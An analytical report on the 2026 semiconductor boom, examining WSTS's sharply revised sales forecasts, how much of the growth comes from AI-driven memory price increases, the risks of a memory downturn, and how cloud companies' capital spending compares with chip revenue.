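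AI accelerators are harder to place in WSTS's categories. Nvidia had revenue of $96.2 billion in the three months to late July 2026, according to AnySilicon's *Global Semiconductor Sales Hit $403 Billion in Q2* (2026). WSTS expects all logic chips to bring in $464 billion in 2026, or about $116 billion in an average quarter. Nvidia's revenue would be more than four fifths of that, leaving implausibly little for every other maker of logic chips. Presumably a good part of Nvidia's revenue falls outside WSTS's logic category, because Nvidia also sells networking equipment and complete systems, and its packages contain memory. WSTS's public tables are not detailed enough to show how much.

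Market experts from WSTS's member companies make the forecast. They meet for three days each May and November, bringing forecasts that their companies have prepared from WSTS's statistics, and adjust these in light of the economy and the markets for the main electronic devices. According to WSTS日本協議会, antitrust law forbids them to discuss future prices or the future balance of supply and demand. Competing companies that agreed on where prices were heading could easily end up fixing them, but prices and shortages are also what a forecaster of chip revenue would most want to discuss.

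WSTS publishes a condensed version of its forecast, with totals for the current and following year by product group and region, and gives the details to members. Its August 2026 release, *Global Semiconductor Market records exceptional growth in Q2 2026* (2026), refers to a forecast "through 2029", so a longer one apparently exists, but the release has figures only for 2026 and 2027.

### What the industry sold in 2026

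The US Semiconductor Industry Association (SIA) publishes WSTS's sales count each month. The table gives the sales figure first announced for each quarter of 2026. The first figure is from Evertiq's *Global semi sales grow 25% from 4Q25 to 1Q26* (2026), the second from AnySilicon, and the third from the Russian news agency ПРАЙМ's *Мировые продажи полупроводников в III квартале выросли на 24%* (2026).

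| Period in 2026 | Sales | Change from previous quarter |
|---|---|---|
| January to March | $298.5bn | +25% |
| April to June | $403.3bn | +35.1% |
| July to September | $517.7bn | +24.1% |
| Nine months | $1,219.5bn | |

Sales in the third quarter alone nearly matched those for all of 2023. They were two and a half times the $208.4 billion that SIA's *Global Semiconductor Sales Increase 15.8% from Q2 to Q3* (2025) reported for the same quarter a year earlier. Sales rose by more than 10 percent in only 10 of the 97 quarters Omdia had tracked up to mid-2026, including the four most recent.

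The table shows a rise from $403.3 billion to $517.7 billion, which is 28 percent, but the SIA reported 24.1 percent. WSTS must have raised its second-quarter count in the meantime, to about $417 billion (517.7 ÷ 1.241). The monthly figures support this. The SIA first put June sales at $134 billion, according to Circuits Assembly's *Global Semiconductor Sales Jump 35% in Second Quarter* (2026), but a month later it was using $137.9 billion, according to 聯合新聞網's *全球半導體產值7月年增135.1%連17個月成長 前七月創新高* (2026). The total for 2025 was also revised, from the $791.7 billion in Ekonomist's *Çip satışlarında tarihi zirve* (2026) to $795.6 billion. All of these revisions were upward and small compared with the growth in sales.

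Each of the SIA's monthly figures is an average of three months. The $172.6 billion for September, published on November 3, is a third of the sales from July to September. Averaging smooths out large swings. The SIA's figure for April rose by 11 percent from March, to $110.5 billion, while the consultancy Future Horizons' *SMU Market Update* (2026) gives a rise of 22.3 percent in WSTS's unsmoothed data.

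Chip companies sold about $1.23 trillion of chips in the first nine months of 2026, including the revised second-quarter figure. That is 68 percent of the $1.803 trillion that WSTS forecast on December 1 for the full year. To reach the forecast, fourth-quarter sales would have to be about $570 billion, or $584 billion based on the figures in the table. That would be 10 to 13 percent more than in the third quarter, about half the slowest quarterly growth so far in 2026. Even with no growth in the fourth quarter, sales for the year would total around $1.75 trillion.

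Chip sales since January 2026 had passed $1 trillion, the old target for 2030, by August, EconoTimes reports. By the end of September, they had not yet reached $1.5 trillion, TSMC's forecast for 2030. If monthly sales then held at September's average of $172.6 billion, the total passed $1.5 trillion in the second half of November, about six months after the Hsinchu symposium.

The SIA was slow to recognize how fast the market was growing. At the start of May its chief executive, John Neuffer, still said sales were on track to reach $1 trillion in 2026, Evertiq reports. But first-quarter sales were $298.5 billion, and three more quarters at that level would have brought the year's total to $1.19 trillion. By August he expected more than $1.5 trillion, in line with WSTS's June forecast.

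### Three forecasts in twelve months

WSTS published three forecasts between December 2025 and December 2026. The first, *Global Semiconductor Market Approaches USD 1 Trillion in 2026* (2025), put 2026 sales just under the $1 trillion previously forecast for 2030. The table compares it with the June 2026 forecast and the December 2026 figures given by Libnanews (2026). The rows for other chips show total sales minus the categories listed separately.

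| | December 2, 2025 | June 2, 2026 | December 1, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sales in 2026** | $975bn | $1,511bn | $1,803bn |
| Memory | $295bn | $804bn | $1,023bn |
| Logic | $391bn | $411bn | $464bn |
| Other chips | $290bn | $296bn | $315bn |
| **Sales in 2027** | – | $1,914bn | $2,599bn |
| Memory | – | $1,062bn | $1,535bn |
| Logic | – | $523bn | $691bn |
| Other chips | – | $329bn | $373bn |

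In its first revision of the 2026 figure, in June, WSTS added $536 billion, of which $509 billion was memory and only $20 billion was logic. In December it added another $292 billion, a quarter of it from chips other than memory, mostly logic. Memory makes up 69 percent of the latest revision to the 2027 forecast. The upgrades have therefore spread somewhat, though most of the added revenue is still memory. Báo Mới's *Thị trường chip toàn cầu* (2026), a Vietnamese report on the December forecast, also describes demand spreading, from GPUs and HBM to ordinary server processors and flash memory.

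According to the Japanese council, the experts raised their forecast for the year by more than $530 billion in June because sales up to March were far above what they had assumed in the previous forecast, and they expected this trend to continue. They took the latest quarter as a new starting point and projected further growth from there.

In August, WSTS published a calculation that replaced the second-quarter forecast with actual sales and kept the growth rates the experts had assumed for later quarters. This raised the total for the year from $1.511 trillion to $1.655 trillion, which shows how sensitive the result is to the starting point. WSTS stresses that this was not a new forecast, but readers can use it to work out what the experts had expected for the second quarter.

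Both totals consist of the first quarter's $298.5 billion plus the sales of the other three quarters. If the later growth rates are fixed, those three quarters together are always the same multiple, m, of second-quarter sales:

298.5 + 403.3 × m = 1,655

This gives an m of about 3.36. Putting the same multiple into the June total,

298.5 + Q2 × 3.36 = 1,511

gives expected second-quarter sales of about $361 billion. The result is approximate, since WSTS probably did the calculation separately for each product. Actual sales were $403 billion, so the experts, who met in Toronto halfway through the quarter, were about $42 billion too low. That miss raised the total for the year by $144 billion, because every extra dollar in the second quarter brought another $2.36 in the third and fourth.

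A weak quarter would lower the starting point for every quarter after it, and the same multiplication would shrink a forecast made this way as quickly as this one grew.

### Where the extra trillion comes from

WSTS expects chip sales to rise by $1,008 billion from 2025 to 2026, more than the industry sold in any year before 2026. The next table breaks this rise down by product. Growth rates for the smaller groups are from 聯合新聞網's *WSTS 估明年全球半導體產值將突破2.5兆美元 提早達到2030目標* (2026) and Libnanews. Their dollar amounts for 2026 are calculated by applying those rates to WSTS's count for 2025. "Micro" is WSTS's name for microprocessors and microcontrollers. Discretes are single components such as diodes and transistors, and optoelectronics are parts that emit or detect light, such as LEDs.

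| Product group | 2025 | 2026 forecast | Growth in 2026 | Share of the rise | Growth in 2027 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Memory | $230bn | $1,023bn | 345% | 79% | 50% |
| Logic | $300bn | $464bn | 55% | 16% | 49% |
| Micro | $85bn | $108bn | 27% | 2% | 33% |
| Analog | $87bn | $104bn | 20% | 2% | 12% |
| Discretes | $31bn | $36bn | 16% | under 1% | 11% |
| Optoelectronics | $43bn | $48bn | 11% | under 1% | 9% |
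| Sensors | $21bn | $21bn | 1% | under 1% | 7% |

WSTS expects memory revenue in 2026 to exceed the revenue of all chips in 2025, which it attributes to demand from AI data centres and higher average selling prices. Memory's share of the market rose from 18 percent in 2023 to 29 percent in 2025 and would reach 57 percent in 2026. For 2027, WSTS forecasts $1.535 trillion from memory alone, more than the $1.5 trillion TSMC forecast for the entire market in 2030.

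Chip sales outside memory are also growing quickly. In WSTS's figures, they rise from $566 billion in 2025 to $780 billion in 2026, an increase of 38 percent, which is several times the usual rate. They reach $1.06 trillion in 2027. TSMC's annual report implied about $984 billion for the market without memory in 2030, on a count that started higher than WSTS's. If WSTS is right about 2027, the market without memory will pass TSMC's 2030 figure three years early, and TSMC's forecast was too low for the chips it knows best as well as for memory.

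Most of this growth, however, is in logic. The five smaller groups together add $49 billion in 2026, about 5 percent of the total rise, and sensors hardly grow. Companies that make these parts supply cars, factories and household goods, and they have had a decent recovery from a slump this year. Sales of analog chips fell in both 2023 and 2024 and did not pass their 2022 level of $89 billion until 2026. The forecast of $1.8 trillion for all chips is therefore of little use for judging these companies' prospects.

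Sales by region show a similar pattern. WSTS expects sales in 2026 to grow by 160 percent in the Americas, 120 percent in Asia Pacific, 85 percent in Europe and 54 percent in Japan. In its June release, it attributed the Americas' faster growth to AI demand and spending on cloud infrastructure. Asia Pacific remains the largest region, with $1.375 trillion expected in 2027, but this partly reflects where companies assemble their equipment. A processor sold to a server factory in Taiwan counts as an Asian sale even if the server ends up in Texas. The regional figures therefore probably understate how much of the demand comes from American data centres.

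### How good the forecasts are

WSTS raised its forecast for 2026 by 85 percent within a year, from $975 billion to $1.803 trillion. This is an enormous error for a forecast that looks only 13 months ahead. Nearly all of it came from memory, where the new forecast is almost three and a half times the old one. The forecast for everything else rose by 15 percent, from $681 billion to $780 billion, which is a respectable error in a year like this one.

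The ban on discussing prices may have contributed to the forecasting error, since prices moved most in memory. But each company could still include its own view of prices in the forecast it brought to the meeting, and outside forecasters, who had no such ban, did little better at first. TechInsights expected growth of 26 percent in January 2026, the same as WSTS, and Zhang's briefing in April pointed to about 45 percent. Later forecasts have moved closer together. Gartner and DIGITIMES also expect at least $1.6 trillion for 2026, with the DIGITIMES forecast reported in 聯合新聞網's *研調估2027半導體產值破2兆美元 台積電市占衝71.3%* (2026).

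A better explanation is that WSTS's experts start from sales that are already a few months old and then assume normal or slightly above-normal growth. The effect is visible even in very short-range forecasts. WSTS日本協議会's *WSTS 2025年秋季半導体市場予測について* (2025) records that the experts met in Rome on November 18 to 20, 2025, with data up to September, and forecast sales of $772 billion for 2025. Chip companies had already sold about $556 billion worth by the end of September, so the forecast implied about $216 billion for the fourth quarter, which was already half over. Actual sales in that quarter were about $240 billion, 11 percent higher. If the experts have made the same mistake again, 2026 sales will be about $1.87 trillion.

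The 2027 forecast is less bold than its 44 percent growth rate suggests. WSTS's total for 2026 requires fourth-quarter sales of $570 billion to $584 billion. If sales then stayed at that level throughout 2027, they would total about $2.3 trillion, around 28 percent more than in 2026, because sales early in 2026 were much lower. Reaching $2.6 trillion would require average quarterly sales in 2027 to be only about 13 percent higher than in the fourth quarter of 2026.

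That requires prices and orders to hold up, and the forecast is based on the expectations of companies that are enjoying the boom. Báo Mới lists risks including stricter rules for American data centres after the Democrats' victory in the November midterm elections and trouble with the funds that customers use to buy Nvidia's chips. It describes the forecast as optimistic despite these risks, because chip companies remain confident about demand.

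WSTS's published figures stop at the end of 2027, and even the unpublished forecast seems to end in 2029, so neither reaches 2030. Projecting continued growth from the latest quarter also gives little warning of the downturns that the chip industry has always had.

Future Horizons counted April 2026 as the 32nd month in a row in which chip sales were higher than a year earlier, and the run continued through September, bringing it to 37 months. The previous record, from 2002 to 2005, was 35 months. Malcolm Penn of Future Horizons considers a correction inevitable because prices are driving the growth, but he admits that he is alone in this opinion and cannot say when the correction will come.

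A downturn would most likely start in memory. WSTS's tables show memory revenue falling from $154 billion in 2021 to $92 billion in 2023, a drop of $62 billion, or 40 percent. The same percentage drop from the level WSTS expects for 2027 would reduce revenue by $614 billion, more than the entire chip industry's sales in 2023.

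## How much of the growth is memory prices

WSTS expects memory to supply 79 percent of the growth in chip sales in 2026, but its published table doesn't forecast how many chips companies will sell, as Libnanews' *Semi-conducteurs : WSTS prévoit 2 600 milliards de dollars de ventes en 2027* (2026) points out. Estimates of the quantity of memory shipped suggest that higher memory prices alone account for roughly 60 to 75 percent of the whole industry's growth in 2026.

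### How AI demand raised memory prices

An AI accelerator can compute faster than ordinary DRAM can supply it with data. HBM supplies data faster by stacking DRAM chips beside the processor, with many more connections between the two. Demand for HBM grew as AI companies moved from mostly training models to running them for customers. While a model writes an answer, it stores intermediate results for all the text so far in a "KV cache" to avoid recomputing them for each new token, so longer texts need more memory.

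AI agents add to memory demand because they call a model in a continuous loop instead of once per question, according to the research firm TrendForce, cited in UDN's *TrendForce統計 預估2027年全球記憶體產值將擴大至1.28兆美元*. Agents also need more CPUs to schedule their work, and each CPU needs its own DRAM. AI servers used to have about one CPU for every eight GPUs, but newer designs have one for every four or even two.

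HBM also needs significantly more wafers than ordinary DRAM to produce the same number of bits, according to TrendForce's *Diverging Memory Market Outlook in 2027 as DRAM Supply Remains Tight* (2026). If the ratio were three to one, a factory making only ordinary DRAM that moved 10 percent of its wafers to HBM would lose 10 percent of its bits and gain back only 3.3 percent, so its total output would fall by almost 7 percent.

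Memory makers had a good reason to accept that loss. In the second quarter of 2025, HBM3e, then the newest HBM in volume production, cost more than four times as much as DDR5, the current standard for ordinary DRAM, according to Evertiq's *Tight DRAM supply to boost DDR5 Contract prices* (2025). But DDR5 prices were rising quickly, and TrendForce expected DDR5 to be more profitable than HBM3e from the first quarter of 2026, which would give makers an incentive to move capacity back. HBM is therefore only part of the explanation for 2026. Cloud companies were also buying huge amounts of ordinary DRAM, both for AI servers and for the general-purpose servers that work alongside them. TrendForce puts 2026 growth in server shipments at 17 percent.

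Makers couldn't build new factories in time. Those due to open in 2027 won't start volume production until the second half of the year, and TrendForce doesn't expect substantial output until 2028. Until then, the three big DRAM makers (Samsung, SK hynix and Micron) are getting more bits out of existing factories, mainly by switching to newer processes that fit more memory on each wafer. They have also bought cleanrooms from other companies and taken over space from their other product lines.

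Buyers of phones, PCs and other consumer goods compete for what is left. In early 2026, suppliers cut deliveries to PC makers, some of which had to buy from module makers at higher prices, according to Evertiq's *DRAM and NAND Flash prices to surge in Q1 2026* (2026). Prices rose even for products in weaker demand. Graphics DRAM, for example, became more expensive because it is made on similar production lines to DDR5. By late 2026, customers of the distributor Avnet Silica had to wait at least 26 weeks for DRAM or flash, the Finnish site ETN reports.

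TrendForce estimates that DRAM supply fell short of demand by only 1 to 2 percent in 2026. Even a gap that small can raise prices a lot, because a cloud company that has bought expensive accelerators can't use them without memory and will pay almost any price for it. Prices would likewise fall sharply if supply exceeded demand by a few percent.

### Prices and bits

Memory makers sell most of their output at contract prices, usually negotiated with large customers every quarter. Spot prices apply to smaller, immediate sales and tend to move first. The table compares TrendForce's contract prices for ordinary DRAM with the revenue of the whole DRAM industry, including HBM. The revenue figures come from Evertiq's *Price rally lifts 4Q25 DRAM revenue 29.4% QoQ* (2026) and *DRAM prices surge* (2026), and from UDN's *TrendForce：第2季DRAM產業營收季增59.5% 供給擴張仍不及需求成長* and *TrendForce：北美CSP追加訂單驅動 第3季DRAM產業營收季增24.5%*.

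| Quarter | Contract price of ordinary DRAM | DRAM revenue | Change in revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Q3 2025 | – | $41.4bn | – |
| Q4 2025 | +45–50% | $53.6bn | +29.4% |
| Q1 2026 | +93–98% | $97.0bn | +81% |
| Q2 2026 | +58–63% (forecast) | $154.7bn | +59.5% |
| Q3 2026 | +13–18% (forecast) | $192.6bn | +24.5% |
| Q4 2026 | +10–15% (forecast) | – | – |

If the forecasts in the table were right, ordinary DRAM costs 5.5 to 6.5 times as much at the end of 2026 as in the third quarter of 2025. TrendForce's early forecasts, like WSTS's, were often too low. For the fourth quarter of 2025, TrendForce first expected prices to rise 8 to 13 percent, then 18 to 23 percent, and they rose 45 to 50 percent.

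Reports disagree on the later quarters. ITHome's *AI 需求旺盛致内存供应紧张，集邦咨询预估 2026Q4 DRAM 合约价环比涨 20%* (2026) gives price rises of about 80 percent for the second quarter and 40 percent for the third. These can't be averages for all DRAM, because revenue grew less than that in both quarters, even though makers shipped slightly more bits in the second. But the table's third-quarter forecast was probably too low, since revenue rose 24.5 percent and TrendForce had expected only a small increase in bits.

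DRAM shipments barely changed in the fourth quarter of 2025. Samsung and SK hynix shipped a few percent more bits than in the third quarter, and Micron shipped 4 percent fewer. But Samsung's average selling price rose by about 40 percent, SK hynix's by around 25 percent and Micron's by 17 percent. These increases were smaller than the rise in contract prices, partly because HBM prices were steadier and partly because Micron had settled its contracts earlier.

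Flash prices followed a similar path. NAND contract prices rose by 33 to 38 percent in the fourth quarter of 2025, and TrendForce expected another rise of the same size in the first quarter of 2026. In the second quarter, the five largest listed makers made $68.9 billion in NAND revenue, 77 percent more than in the first. UDN's *TrendForce：五大NAND Flash合計第2季營收季增77% 美光排名升至第三* attributes the increase mainly to higher selling prices.

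To divide the growth for the whole year, one needs an estimate of how many more bits the industry will ship. Micron expects growth in the low 20s percent for DRAM and the mid-20s for NAND, according to Tom's Hardware's *Micron now has an 88% margin on consumer memory*. Taking 23 percent for all memory in 2026, and WSTS's forecast that memory revenue will rise from $230 billion to $1,023 billion, the change in price per bit is

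(1,023 ÷ 230) ÷ 1.23 ≈ 3.6

so the average bit costs about 3.6 times as much as in 2025. At 2025 prices, the extra bits would have added only $53 billion to revenue. The other $740 billion of the increase exists because prices went up.

That split slightly understates the effect of quantity, because it attributes to price all the extra money that the additional bits earn by selling at 2026 prices instead of 2025 prices. At 2026 prices, the additional bits bring in $191 billion, which leaves $602 billion for the price rise on the quantity sold in 2025. Higher memory prices therefore account for $602 billion to $740 billion, or 60 to 73 percent, of the $1,008 billion that WSTS expects the whole chip market to gain in 2026.

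Gartner's August forecast includes less memory revenue, but the same method gives a similar result, 62 to 76 percent. In April, Gartner (2026) directly estimated price rises of 125 percent for DRAM and 234 percent for NAND over the year. It has since raised its memory revenue forecast by about a third, so those price estimates are presumably out of date.

A shift towards more expensive products could also raise the average price per bit, even if no single product's price went up. HBM, the most obvious candidate, seems instead to have slowed the average's rise in the first half of 2026. SK hynix's average price rose less than its rivals' in the second quarter, which TrendForce attributes to SK hynix selling the largest share of HBM among the big three. By the third quarter SK hynix's price was rising fastest, after it had sharply raised its prices for cloud companies.

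### Fewer phones and PCs

TSMC had expected scarce memory to reduce phone shipments in 2026, and TrendForce's later reports support this. Phone production was still shrinking in the fourth quarter as makers used up their stocks of cheap memory, according to UDN's *集邦：AI Server增量需求支撐第4季記憶體合約價漲勢 DRAM季增10-15%*. Makers have passed some of the cost on to customers, so customers keep their old devices longer. Makers have also put less storage into mainstream PCs. Higher memory prices therefore reduce both the number of devices sold and the amount of memory in each one.

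Memory probably doesn't explain the whole decline. Notebook shipments were already weak in early 2026, but TrendForce didn't expect the stock of finished notebooks to consist of machines built with expensive parts until the fourth quarter. If so, much of the damage to PC sales is still to come. TrendForce expects phone and notebook shipments to fall again in 2027. Gartner's Rajeev Rajput said in April that high memory prices would destroy or at least delay demand outside AI into 2028, according to Network World's *AI is turning the semiconductor market into a $1.6 trillion industry* (2026).

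These lost sales have so far cost the memory makers nothing. In Micron's latest reported quarter, its unit for phones and PCs was the only one that shipped fewer bits, yet it earned a gross margin of 88 percent. TrendForce expects bits shipped in enterprise SSDs, the flash drives that data centres use, to grow by more than 80 percent in 2026. Total NAND flash bits are growing only by a mid-20s percentage, which leaves little growth for other buyers.

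This makes the industry more dependent on data centres than the revenue figures show. In earlier shortages, chipmakers could hope that falling prices would bring phone and PC buyers back. That could still happen, but prices would have to fall far below those in WSTS's forecast.

### Earlier memory cycles

Memory revenue has doubled quickly before. According to WSTS, it rose from $77 billion in 2016 to $158 billion in 2018, then fell 33 percent to $106 billion in 2019. It recovered by 2021, then fell 40 percent over the next two years, including a 29 percent drop in 2023. It also roughly halved in 2001, after the dot-com crash.

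Recoveries can be just as steep. In spring 2024, WSTS (2024) forecast that memory sales would grow 76.8 percent that year, and they grew slightly more.

These swings happen mainly because memory is a fairly standardised product. One company's DDR5 can replace another's, so makers compete on price. Most of their costs are for factories they have already built, so when demand weakens, each maker is better off if it keeps producing and sells more cheaply, even though this pushes prices down for all of them. Foundries have steadier business because they sell mostly on long contracts, as Evertiq's *AI boom set to push memory revenues far beyond foundry market* (2026) explains.

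TrendForce says the current boom differs from that of 2017 to 2019 because it comes from running AI models, and because cloud companies, not device makers, are driving demand. But TrendForce also attributes the earlier boom largely to cloud data centres, and memory revenue fell by a third when it ended, so demand from cloud companies may not prevent another fall.

### Long contracts and new factories

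The contracts are a better argument that this time is different. Micron has signed agreements that run from 2026 through 2030 and oblige customers to pay for agreed volumes whether or not they take them, according to Fortune (2026). Customers have backed these agreements with $18 billion in cash deposits and $4 billion in letters of credit. Each contract has a maximum price, roughly the market price in the second quarter of 2026, and a minimum price that would still give Micron a higher gross margin than its peak in earlier cycles, which was in the low 60s percent.

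That minimum sounds high, but current prices are so far above cost that there is a long way to fall before they reach it. Micron's gross margin was 87 percent in the quarter to early September, Asianet Newsable's *MU Stock Drops After Hours* reports, so a chip that sold for $100 cost about $13 to make. At a margin of 62 percent the same chip would sell for

13 ÷ (1 − 0.62) ≈ $34

A slightly higher floor than that, 65 percent, gives $37. If costs stay the same, prices could therefore drop by more than 60 percent before reaching the contract floor. This is only a rough guide because it uses Micron's company-wide margin rather than the margin on the chips under contract. It suggests that the contracts protect Micron from losses much better than they protect the industry's revenue forecasts.

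These agreements also cover only part of the market. In June, Micron had 16 of them, apparently for about 20 percent of its DRAM volume and a third of its NAND, according to an earnings summary on the brokerage site moomoo. The $22 billion guarantee is modest for five years of purchases, since it equals about five weeks of Micron's revenue at its latest rate.

TrendForce estimates that by the fourth quarter, price caps in long-term agreements applied to nearly half of all DRAM purchases. For now the caps hold revenue down. They may also hurt companies without a contract, because suppliers have less left to sell them. In *Memory makers tighten supply as DRAM price rally extends into 2027*, Han (2026) expects the imbalance between supply and demand to worsen in 2027 as memory makers sign more of these agreements.

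Limited capacity is a good reason to expect high DRAM prices through 2027, but a much weaker one for 2030, because memory makers are spending heavily to expand it. Micron invested $27.4 billion in its 2026 financial year and plans to invest about $25 billion in the first half of the next. Most of the latest increase in its planned spending is for construction, largely to make cleanroom space available from late 2028. SEMI expects worldwide sales of chipmaking equipment to reach a record $229 billion in 2028, with advanced memory driving the spending in Korea. If several makers open new factories at around the same time, supply could jump, much as it did in 1985, just as the first rush of AI construction slows.

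The downturn in NAND flash memory prices may already have begun. In November, TrendForce cut its forecast for the rise in NAND contract prices in the fourth quarter of 2026 from 15 to 20 percent to between 8 and 13 percent, according to UDN's *中系CSP下修訂單 2027年NAND Flash供需將反轉走跌*. Spot prices had recently dropped by more than 20 percent. TrendForce now expects contract prices to fall by up to 5 percent in the first quarter of 2027, and possibly faster after that, while the industry ships 25 to 30 percent more bits over the year.

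Stockpiles are part of the reason. Chinese cloud companies had built up large inventories of enterprise SSDs, and when they couldn't get enough GPUs to go with them, they cut their orders for 2027 by more than American companies had raised theirs. Something similar could happen in DRAM, where PC makers kept buying in the fourth quarter despite weak sales because they feared a shortage in 2027. Nobody outside these companies knows how much of the DRAM they bought in 2026 was stockpiled.

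DRAM has held up better so far. Some Chinese cloud companies also reduced their DRAM orders, but American ones immediately bought what they gave up, according to UDN's *中系 CSP 需求下修壓抑價格展望 2027年記憶體產值增速放緩*. EconoTimes' *TrendForce Sees DRAM Price Growth Slowing After 2026 Fourth Quarter* (2026) reports that TrendForce expects DRAM prices to rise 5 to 10 percent in the first quarter of 2027, 3 to 8 percent in the second, and 0 to 5 percent in each of the last two.

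Even with these small price rises, TrendForce expects DRAM revenue to grow 69 percent in 2027, to $1.15 trillion. It expects NAND revenue to grow 29 percent, to $419 billion, even as NAND prices fall. As in WSTS's forecast, much of this growth comes from the high starting level at the end of 2026. The two forecasts total $1.57 trillion, close to WSTS's $1.535 trillion for all memory.

Customers may not be able to pay that much. In August, TrendForce's *Memory Prices Soar* (2026) estimated that memory would take 47 percent of the large cloud companies' capital expenditure in 2026 and 68 percent in 2027, and that this expenditure would grow by 50 percent in 2027. For every $100 they spend in 2026, $47 would go on memory and $53 on everything else. In 2027 they would spend $150, $102 of it on memory and $48 on everything else. They would therefore spend less on accelerators, buildings and power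 than the year before, during a construction boom, while WSTS expects sales of logic chips to grow by 49 percent. These forecasts are hard to reconcile, so either the cloud companies will spend more than TrendForce expected or memory will cost them less.

Buyers already seem to be economising on memory. ITHome reports that Nvidia is considering HBM stacks of 8 layers instead of 12 for its Rubin Ultra processor. This would cut the HBM in each GPU by a third and let the same supply of DRAM support 50 percent more GPUs.

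### How far memory would have to fall

WSTS forecasts $1,535 billion of memory sales in 2027 and $1,064 billion for all other chips. If sales of other chips stay at that level, the total drops below $1.5 trillion only when memory revenue drops below $436 billion. The fall this takes is

(1,535 − 436) ÷ 1,535 ≈ 72 percent

The next table applies the declines from earlier memory downturns to the 2027 forecast. The last column also lowers revenue from other chips to the $780 billion that WSTS expects for 2026, instead of assuming it is unaffected. Some drop in that revenue is likely, because the cloud companies that buy so much of the memory also buy the accelerators.

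| Fall in memory revenue | Memory | Total, other chips unchanged | Total, other chips back at 2026 level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 29% (2023) | $1,090bn | $2,154bn | $1,870bn |
| 33% (2019) | $1,028bn | $2,092bn | $1,808bn |
| 40% (2021 to 2023) | $921bn | $1,985bn | $1,701bn |
| 50% (roughly 2001) | $768bn | $1,832bn | $1,548bn |
| 72% | $430bn | $1,494bn | $1,210bn |

A repeat of any of the earlier falls would leave the market at $1.5 trillion or more, even with the drop in other chips included. TSMC's forecast for 2030 therefore looks low, provided that sales first reach the level WSTS forecasts for 2027.

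Percentage declines from earlier cycles may be too mild a test, though, because memory revenue had never risen this far before it fell. It doubled between 2016 and 2018, while WSTS forecasts that it will grow almost sevenfold between 2025 and 2027. The declines can also be compared with the gains that preceded them. In 2019 memory lost nearly two thirds of what it had gained since 2016, and by 2023 it had lost more than its entire 2021 gain. For total chip revenue to fall below $1.5 trillion with other chips unchanged, memory would have to lose 84 percent of its gain since 2025, which is between those two cases.

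Memory revenue of $436 billion would still be 1.9 times the 2025 figure. If the number of bits grows by 23 percent in both 2026 and 2027, the average bit at that level of revenue would cost about a quarter more than in 2025. Memory would therefore still be more expensive after a fall of 72 percent than it was before most of the price rise.

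## What changed in demand for AI chips

Memory prices rose because cloud companies were willing to pay very high prices for the chips, so any forecast for 2030 depends on how long those companies keep spending. Their budgets for 2026 are almost three times what they spent in 2024. But the budgets changed far less during 2026 than the chip forecasts did, and the entire increase in budgets since 2025 could pay for less than a third of the growth in chip sales.

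### What the cloud companies spend

Amazon, Microsoft, Alphabet (Google's parent) and Meta are the largest builders of AI data centres. In May 2025, the latest full-year figures were for 2024, when their capital expenditure (spending on long-lived assets such as buildings and servers) was about $250 billion. It rose to $410 billion in 2025, according to a Wall Street Journal tally in Mint's *Big tech strikes gold with AI, but at a steep cost* (2026). The 2024 total follows from figures in *Follow the CAPEX* (Fitzgerald, 2026), which calculates that the four spent just over $210 billion from July to September 2026, or 84 percent of their spending in all of 2024.

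By the start of May 2026, their plans for the year added up to as much as $725 billion, according to Business Standard's *Alphabet, Amazon outpace Meta in AI race during earnings bonanza* (2026). The total has hardly changed since.

The table shows the companies' guidance for calendar 2026. Amazon's 2025 figure is from D'Innocenzio (2026), *Amazon offers cautious view after disappointing 3Q results*. The 2025 figures for Alphabet and Meta are October 2025 forecasts, reported in Reuters' *Alphabet hikes capex again after earnings beat on strong ad, cloud demand* (2025) and Newsday (2025). Microsoft's 2025 figure is the remainder of the $410 billion.

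| | 2025 | 2026 plan in early 2026 | 2026 plan in October | July to September 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $128bn | $200bn | $220bn | $78.7bn |
| Alphabet | $91–93bn | $175–185bn | $195–205bn | $51.4bn |
| Microsoft | about $119bn | $140bn or more (estimate) | $170bn | $45.2bn |
| Meta | $70–72bn | $115–135bn | $135–145bn | $34.9bn |
| Total | $410bn | $640bn or more | $720–740bn | $210bn |

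The companies have not given figures for 2027, but Amazon expects to spend "meaningfully more" and Alphabet expects its spending to "increase significantly". Fitzgerald thinks the four companies will likely spend a combined $1 trillion. Bank of America's estimate for the largest cloud companies goes up to $1.163 trillion, according to LaC News24's *Big tech, utili record ma Wall Street trema* (2026).

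If the four companies kept spending at their third-quarter rate, they would spend $840 billion in 2027. To reach $1 trillion, they would need to spend only 19 percent more per quarter on average. Their spending growth would then slow to 37 percent, from 78 percent in 2026. WSTS expects chip sales to grow somewhat faster in 2027, by 44 percent.

The four companies' budget increases explain little of the rise in chip forecasts during 2026. Between January and October, the companies raised their spending plans for the year by about $90 billion, while WSTS raised its forecast for 2026 chip sales by $828 billion over roughly the same months. Business Standard attributes part of Meta's increase to higher component prices, so some of the extra money bought no extra chips.

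The companies plan to spend $310 billion to $330 billion more in 2026 than in 2025, while WSTS expects chip sales to rise by $1,008 billion. Even if every additional dollar went to chip companies, it would cover less than a third of that rise. Part of the rest comes from smaller AI cloud companies, Chinese ones, governments and ordinary businesses, and from phone and PC makers, who pay the higher memory prices on chips used outside AI data centres. Timing and stockpiles may also matter, because a memory maker records its sale before the finished server appears in a cloud company's accounts.

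### Where a data centre dollar goes

Alphabet's spending gives a rough idea of how the money divides. In the third quarter of 2026, about 65 percent of its spending on technical infrastructure went to servers and networking equipment, and the other 35 percent went to the data centres that house them.

The $65 in every $100 is an upper limit for chips, because a server also contains circuit boards, power supplies, cables and a steel rack, and the company that assembles it takes a margin. Alphabet doesn't break the $65 down further, but chips are by far the most expensive part of an AI server. If they make up 70 to 90 percent of the cost, chip companies receive $46 to $59 of each $100, or about half. At that rate, they would receive roughly $365 billion of the four companies' 2026 budgets, a fifth of the $1.8 trillion that WSTS expects for the whole market.

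The share may be higher at the other three companies, because Alphabet designs many of its own accelerators, called TPUs, and so avoids paying Nvidia's margin on them. Nvidia sold $60.1 billion of data centre products to hyperscalers, the largest cloud companies, in the three months to late October, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia's revenue hits $115.8 billion as Vera Rubin generates $20 billion* (2026). That is 29 percent of what the four spent in the third quarter, though Nvidia may count other companies as hyperscalers.

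Given these numbers, TrendForce's estimate that memory takes 47 percent of the large cloud companies' capital expenditure in 2026 looks too high, and its estimate of 68 percent for 2027 even more so. If memory took 47 percent, Alphabet's split would leave only $18 of each $100 for accelerators, CPUs, networking and everything else in the server, well below Nvidia's share alone. Nvidia's share overlaps somewhat with memory's, because its prices include the HBM in its products, but probably not by enough to explain the gap.

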